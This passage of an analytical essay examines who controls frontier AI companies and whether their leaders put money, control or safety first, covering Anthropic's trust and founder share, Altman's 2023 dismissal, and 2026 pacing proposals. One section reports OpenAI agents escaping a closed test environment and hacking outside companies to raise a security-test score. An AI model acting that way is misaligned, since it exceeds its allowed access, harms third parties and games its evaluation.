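Anthropic's founders wanted people with no financial interest in the company to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested members" whose power over the board would grow over time. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it brought together experts in AI and ethics. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. In autumn 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah,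 who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would vote against it. They could remove Amodei in the same way. The charter in force shortly before the listing required the company to notify the trustees before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently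 capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Under that charter, a vacancy can also give the chief executive more power. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months, he could therefore have prevailed in a vote on delaying a model even if all the trust's directors had opposed him.

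Before the listing, the founders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they wanted extra votes to insulate themselves from outside shareholders. Companies usually do this with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Anthropic instead created a single share with no financial value, held by a company the seven founders own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

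Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders vote on how to use this share, so any four of them can direct it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amodei therefore needs the support of three other founders to direct the share, though one of them may be his sister. Reuters reported, in a story Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), that founders lose their vote if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed from their positions for serious misconduct or a similar "cause". This suggests that Amodei would keep his vote if the board dismissed him merely for moving too fast.

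The founders' control lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Reuters also mentions successors, so the share might outlast the founders. Once the founders' control lapses, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, and a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace them all (Reuters, cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trust would keep its power to elect the majority of directors, and that power has no end date.

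Under the trust's original rules, which have since changed, a large enough majority of shareholders could alter or abolish it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked, and had not published the trust agreement. Anthropic published the agreement in October 2026 as an attachment to its IPO filing (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). The filing also created employee shares that have no financial value and vote only on certain matters, as a tie-breaker (Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

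So the trustees can dismiss Amodei unless the other founders and the staff unite behind him. This makes the trust a much stronger check on one founder who has lost his colleagues' confidence than on seven founders who agree with one another, as Anthropic's seem to have done for most of a decade.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but controls around 61 per cent of the vote, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending this arrangement, and he has voted the proposals down. They also tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Reuters presents the settlement as a case of a founder ignoring investors to his own detriment.

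Shareholder James McRitchie also sued to make Meta's directors consider harm to the rest of the economy. He argued in a Delaware court that most of Meta's investors own shares in many companies, so they lose when Meta profits at the other companies' expense. In 2024 the judge dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duty to investors as owners of that company, not as owners of other companies. The directors of an ordinary company that builds AI may therefore ignore much of the danger it poses to others.

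Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run Alphabet, but they hold slightly more than half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Hassabis has no such shares and reports to Pichai, who could dismiss him, so he has less protection than any of the other five leaders. His motives can influence how Google DeepMind does research, but others can overrule him on when a model goes into Google's products.

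Before the merger with xAI, Musk held a minority of SpaceX's shares but 79 per cent of its votes. Reuters reported that the company's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power with him and let him keep control of the board. Unlike Amodei, Musk does not have to persuade three colleagues. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf.

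### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora), and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had backgrounds in policy and technology. Investors had no seats. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

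Toner later gave some of the board's reasons for firing Altman. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said they had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. But this secrecy meant that they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the news, or chosen a permanent successor.

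Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The directors approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and leading the combined company, but he declined. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

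On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed it. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors might have been right, since they had no duty to investors and their charter put humanity first, but few people who had spent years building the company would have found that persuasive. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

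Until they sold their shares, employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, even if they doubted him. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy the shares at roughly three times the price of a sale earlier that year, but Thrive had not yet paid.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Without its offer, hundreds of them would have had to look for work at different companies, and the directors could have waited for some to change their minds. Microsoft could hire them all and had promised to match their pay. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft and had signed the letter to put pressure on the board, but the directors couldn't safely assume that the staff were bluffing.

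Altman returned on the night of 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The reviewers found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the decision had not been about product safety or the pace of development.

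This limits what the episode can show about safety and profit, because the directors asked the staff to accept an unexplained dismissal, not to choose between the two. A board that had published evidence of a dangerous release and had a respected successor ready might have kept more employees. Even so, directors with full legal authority could not replace a chief executive whom staff and investors supported. The current boards of OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same difficulty. Anthropic's employees would also have formal votes against the trust, although an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the voting shares, according to Rijo.

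### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to limit their owner's power by agreement. When Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, they also signed an agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI they created. Google never publicly named the board's members. The board reportedly met once in 2015 with Musk present, and he helped found a competitor later that year.

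In 2015 Google reorganised itself into a group of companies under Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders began negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their proposals was a legal structure used by non-profit groups. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson, who wrote that report, recounts in her book *Supremacy* that DeepMind's leaders told their staff in 2017 that a separation was coming.

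Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Nearly all its revenue came from Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of computers and money on that scale, and Google had little reason to pay for a laboratory it no longer controlled. A council made up largely of senior Google executives oversaw DeepMind instead of an outside board. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

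OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman but lacked the support of the staff and investors. DeepMind's founders had sold their shares, so they had no legal authority even though their staff were loyal. They could have resigned together, as Amodei and his colleagues did at OpenAI, but Hassabis and Legg stayed.

It is hard to determine why Hassabis sought independence for DeepMind. He may have wanted to protect the public from a company's commercial interests, or to protect his own authority from Pichai. A non-profit structure would have served both aims. If he had succeeded, he might have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, as he has said he would have liked. But after ChatGPT became popular, the sponsors of an independent DeepMind would probably have wanted a competing product too.

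### The case for and against founder control

The founders' defenders argue that somebody has to be able to refuse investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking shareholders for patience while it loses billions of dollars. If those shareholders could replace the founders, Amodei might lose his job over a three-month delay for safety tests. Anthropic warned investors that it may put its mission ahead of their returns. The examples it gives of its restraint are limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators. However, it made these choices before the founders had their controlling share, so they are not evidence that the share was necessary.

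Founder control protects a leader just as well from critics who want more caution. Meta's shareholders asked for more care over children's safety, and Zuckerberg's votes defeated them. Anthropic also faces such critics. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it is trying to make companies compete on safety. Even if these critics bought shares and won over every other public investor, the founders, with 50.1 per cent, would still outvote them.

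Corporate lawyers usually object to founder control for a different reason. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), argue that the danger grows as founders sell their shares but keep their votes, because they bear less and less of the cost of their own bad decisions. Anthropic's arrangement takes this very far. Since each founder has to keep only 2 per cent of his or her 1.4 per cent stake to retain a say, all seven could control most votes with:

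7 × 1.4% × 2% ≈ 0.2% of the company.

This is partly an advantage for someone who fears that profit will make AI companies reckless. A founder with few shares left gains little from a higher share price, so he has less reason to hurry a release for money. But the shares also helped tie his interests to other people's. Without them, the company's direction depends even more on the founders' goals and judgement. The case for founder control therefore depends on how far the particular founders can be trusted, and they usually write the rules while they are most popular with investors.

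Dividing control among several people reduces this risk. Four of Anthropic's seven founders could overrule Amodei on a shareholder vote, whereas nobody at Meta or SpaceX could outvote Zuckerberg or Musk. OpenAI's founders quarrelled over this in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever refused to give one person lasting control. But Anthropic's founders are friends who left the same company together and whose wealth rises and falls together, so they are less likely to correct one another than strangers would be.

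### Whether profit wears these structures down

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift", in which a company can lose its principles even if most of its owners share them. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 while it is careful and would be worth $120 if it cared only about profit. A buyer who intends to drop the principles offers $110. Each small shareholder knows his decision will hardly affect the result, so he sells for the extra $10, and the buyer gains control and drops the principles.

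Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, raised a similar concern about AI companies in the Harvard Business Review soon after Altman's return. He argued that unusual boards and charters cannot by themselves remove the pressure to make a profit, because the companies still depend on people who expect a financial return. A 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tallarita returned to the subject in an interview, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

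OpenAI's history shows that a company can drift from its mission without a takeover, if its own leaders decide that the mission requires more capital. When OpenAI first accepted investors in 2019, and again when it removed the cap on their profits in 2025, it needed more money and gave up a restriction that investors disliked. No hostile buyer was involved, and the same leaders remained in charge throughout. The 2025 restructuring added some safeguards, including the safety committee's power to halt releases, but the attorneys general had to insist on them.

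One reply is that foundations have controlled large companies for generations without such a decline. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of its shares, and a public authority supervises it. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that companies controlled by such foundations tend to survive longer than others. But these companies could usually pay for their growth out of earnings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise enormous sums before making lasting profits.

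Fried and Reiter are more accommodating. They think Anthropic had a better model than OpenAI because, under the rules before the listing, a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. Investors may refuse to finance a company if people with no money at stake can ruin it and nobody can remove them. The power to terminate the trust makes the investment acceptable, and requiring a large enough majority prevents shareholders from using that power over an ordinary disagreement. But halting an extremely profitable model would not be an ordinary disagreement, and that is when the public would most need the trustees to prevail.

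Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" beyond a purpose and voting rights. At present, Anthropic largely assesses itself. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company defines success under five headings and judges its own progress, and the trust adds closing comments. Daniela Amodei writes there that she would not expect anyone to take the progress "on faith". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

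Anthropic's listing does not fit the simplest version of the drift argument, in which the pressure of profit gives shareholders more formal power. Demand for its shares was so strong that investors accepted almost no influence over the company, and if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, they can no longer end the trust without the founders' support. But the power they lost went mainly to the founders and staff, who own many shares, rather than to the trustees, who own none.

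## What the leaders did when their aims conflicted

A leader's conduct reveals most about his motives when his aims conflict. The table shows what a leader who put money, control or safety first would probably have done in four such situations.

| Situation | Money first | Control first | Safety first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a strong chatbot before ChatGPT exists, 2022 | release it | release it and set the pattern for others | hold it back |
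| A pause would stop Musk's rivals but not yet Musk, 2023 | support it and keep building | support it and keep building | support it and hold back his own project too |
| A promise to stop may soon become expensive, 2023 to 2026 | drop it | drop it | keep it, unless stopping alone would help nobody |
| All the companies might slow down together, 2026 | agree, and sell as much as possible until then | agree, if he helps to write the rules | agree, and meanwhile take the cautious steps that need no partner |

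### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, whose foundation had given the institute millions of dollars. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

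Musk was already setting up xAI, and within weeks journalists reported he had bought thousands of the specialised chips needed to train large models. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have delayed OpenAI by half a year and ended before xAI had any training it needed to stop. Someone who put safety first might have waited to buy the chips, unless, like Musk, he did not expect a pause.

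Musk's conduct once he had something to lose is better evidence of his motives. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which led several benchmarks, without the report on safety tests that frontier companies usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a short report in August. Musk had justified entering the race by saying that others were careless, but he did not delay Grok 4 by the few weeks it would have taken to show more care than they did.

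### Anthropic moves to the front

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. In "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, the company said it had used the model for safety research first because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers once the best public models had nearly caught up. This is one of the clearest cases of a frontier company putting caution ahead of money. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so the sacrifice would have looked smaller to Amodei then than it does now.

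Anthropic told investors something different in a fundraising document, extracts of which TechCrunch published in April 2023. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Some people close to the company, reportedly including its early investor Dustin Moskovitz, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not release a model that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had never published such a promise, but it had clearly abandoned its practice of 2022.

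In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends being ahead. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and wins staff and customers as a result, which pushes its rivals to copy the practice. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

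*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the footnote as part of its case against Amodei. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require, especially since Anthropic could set an example from second place. By Amodei's own account, a leader concerned only with safety has to choose between more influence over rivals and a slower field. Since 2024 Amodei has chosen influence, which is also what a leader who wanted money or control would have done.

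Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. The company's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 supports Amodei's claim. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and moved to label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Someone who put money first would have agreed to the Pentagon's demand, but the dispute concerned how people use AI, and refusing did not slow Anthropic's research.

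### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels of danger and required specific safeguards at each level. It also required Anthropic to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others similarly promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

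The companies later loosened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind had already warned that it might not adopt some of its safeguards unless others did. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model it placed at its third level of danger, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders.

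On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors rushed ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay is weakest when the race is closest, because if a competitor released an equally good model within days of Anthropic's, Anthropic would not clearly be leading and would not have to wait.

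Anthropic dropped this promise in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. If Amodei had put money first, he would probably have given in to the Pentagon as well. Anthropic lost revenue when it lost the government as a customer, but it stayed at the frontier, whereas a pause could have made it fall behind. His choices that week fit Cowen's view that the leaders worry most about losing the race. They also fit Kaplan's explanation, since a pause by one company may protect nobody, while a ban on surveillance protects people from that company's model even if its rivals have no such ban.

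### From the summer of 2026 to the accord

In June 2026 Anthropic explicitly called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as the first frontier company to do so. The company also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

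On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He did this without waiting for competitors, which shows that a frontier company can stop alone, at least briefly. OpenAI had a financial reason to continue, but it also had legal reasons to stop because its software was breaking into other firms. It probably lost little by pausing, since it released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after the disclosure.

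A week after that disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) rejects the charge of ulterior motives. He says that he signed because he agreed with the statement and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. But signing didn't require anyone to change anything at work, so even the sincere signatories gave up little.

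Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The company also endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It expected the world to need a slower pace "at some point in the future", which did not require OpenAI to slow anything in July.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulation that year, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body that would operate under federal oversight and start with voluntary reviews. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Amodei's plan is the hardest to explain as a wish for control, since it would let the government block his own company's products. But it might still favor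 Anthropic, whose lawyers and security staff could help it satisfy such an agency more easily than a start-up would.

In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

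On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei made clear that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to break a promise unnoticed and reduce its secrecy somewhat, but they don't slow it down.

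He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because he feared that within six to twelve months agents like those in the OpenAI incident could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This view is convenient for someone whose company was behind in 2023, but he had made a similar argument in 2017, when he told Wiblin that some safety problems might be solvable only in the last years before AGI.

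Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal within days (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*; Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Hassabis also backed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but concluded that the industry should not police itself.

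Anthropic was ahead commercially, but OpenAI had just released the most capable public model, as measured by the research group Epoch AI. So Amodei could have wanted a slowdown to protect his company's commercial lead or to catch up technically. Musk's company trailed both, and he could have wanted time to catch up, as in 2023. Altman could have wanted to preserve OpenAI's technical lead. All of them could also have been alarmed about AI. Their support doesn't show which explanation is right, because it committed them to nothing until the others agreed.

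On 29 September President Trump hosted Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Their companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

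Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two and a half weeks earlier he had asked for limits on the speed of development, and the accord contained none. Refusing to sign would have provoked an administration already hostile to Anthropic and would not have slowed anyone's development, so a leader with any of the three aims had reason to sign.

On the same day, Altman presented more independent AI products at OpenAI's annual developer conference. While he was speaking, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI missed a chance to be cautious without needing anyone else's agreement. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company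 was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which made the delay easier to afford.

### From the accord to December

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so in the 67 days between the two releases one would have expected:

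14 × 67 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.6 points.

The actual rise was 5. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a slowdown. The company whose leader had asked for a slowdown set the new record, and by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that record.

Anthropic was blunter about slowing down alone in its October filing for its share sale. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also presents "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as its core business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Companies have to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business, which explains part of the difference in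 tone, but not why Anthropic would build its strategy around a process that its chief executive was unsure anyone should pursue.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. A company would keep such information secret whether it feared a faster race or wanted to protect its trade secrets.

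In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace all frontier development. He suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

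Some of his other requests went against Anthropic's financial interest. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they caused. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

Pachocki made a more technical proposal that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted companies to set common limits based on perplexity, or loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures, though companies rarely share such data.

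Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (summarized in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safeguards improved, but each further step would first require proof that the safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (also quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), but in the same post they called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), *People must remain in control of the future*). He is largely right if OpenAI decides for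 itself when to loosen the limits, but they could still hold the company back if someone else decides.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but he did not think loss could serve as a limit by itself. Loss leaves out what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to put more effort into that second stage. His objection is technically sound, but neither company is neutral about the choice of measure, since a limit on loss would be less restrictive for whichever of them relies more on reinforcement learning.

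### Whether slowing alone would achieve anything

Critics say these leaders ask for restraint while doing the opposite. The people Mills (2026) interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* doubted that safety could compete with the profits investors expect on more than $7 trillion of planned spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that the companies should stop using their enormous computing power to improve models, which would itself force a slowdown.

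Like Kaplan, the leaders say that if they slowed down alone, their rivals would carry on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same argument against a national slowdown, saying that China would not pause. Antitrust law may also hinder a joint slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that American authorities could treat an agreement to hold back models as an illegal restriction of output, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating.

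This answer is a good defence against the charge that Amodei or Altman should simply have stopped, but it does little to justify setting a new record. A company can also match the best public models without passing them, as Anthropic did in 2022. A company that did so would keep most of its customers and its influence on policy, and it would stop giving its rivals a new target. It would probably earn less, and its leader would have to accept second place.

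Companies can also take cautious steps without a partner, as with Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also began to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace. If companies reach such an agreement and the share of Anthropic's computing power spent on improving models doesn't fall, outsiders will have reason to doubt that it wanted to slow down.

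### Political spending

Some of the leaders and their companies have spent heavily to influence AI laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI and wants a single national framework, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. They also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. These gifts were personal and did not come from OpenAI. By early 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own political committees, mainly to help state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

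Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. In a September 2026 post quoted by Axios, Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. He has his own reasons to dislike OpenAI's president, but the accusation concerns specific bills, so others can check it.

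Brockman could consistently want national or international limits and oppose 50 different state laws. But he put money into politics well before he proposed limits, and that money helped the opponents of rules that already existed or were close to passing. Anthropic's donation fits its stated aims better. The donation could also benefit Anthropic if new rules burdened its rivals more than they burdened it, although it gave a hostile administration another reason to accuse the company of regulatory capture.

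Several leaders faced the same test in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them if they did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, but the governor vetoed it. Musk's support is better evidence of concern about safety than his signature in 2023, because this time the rules would have covered his own company, xAI.

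### Staff who paid to speak

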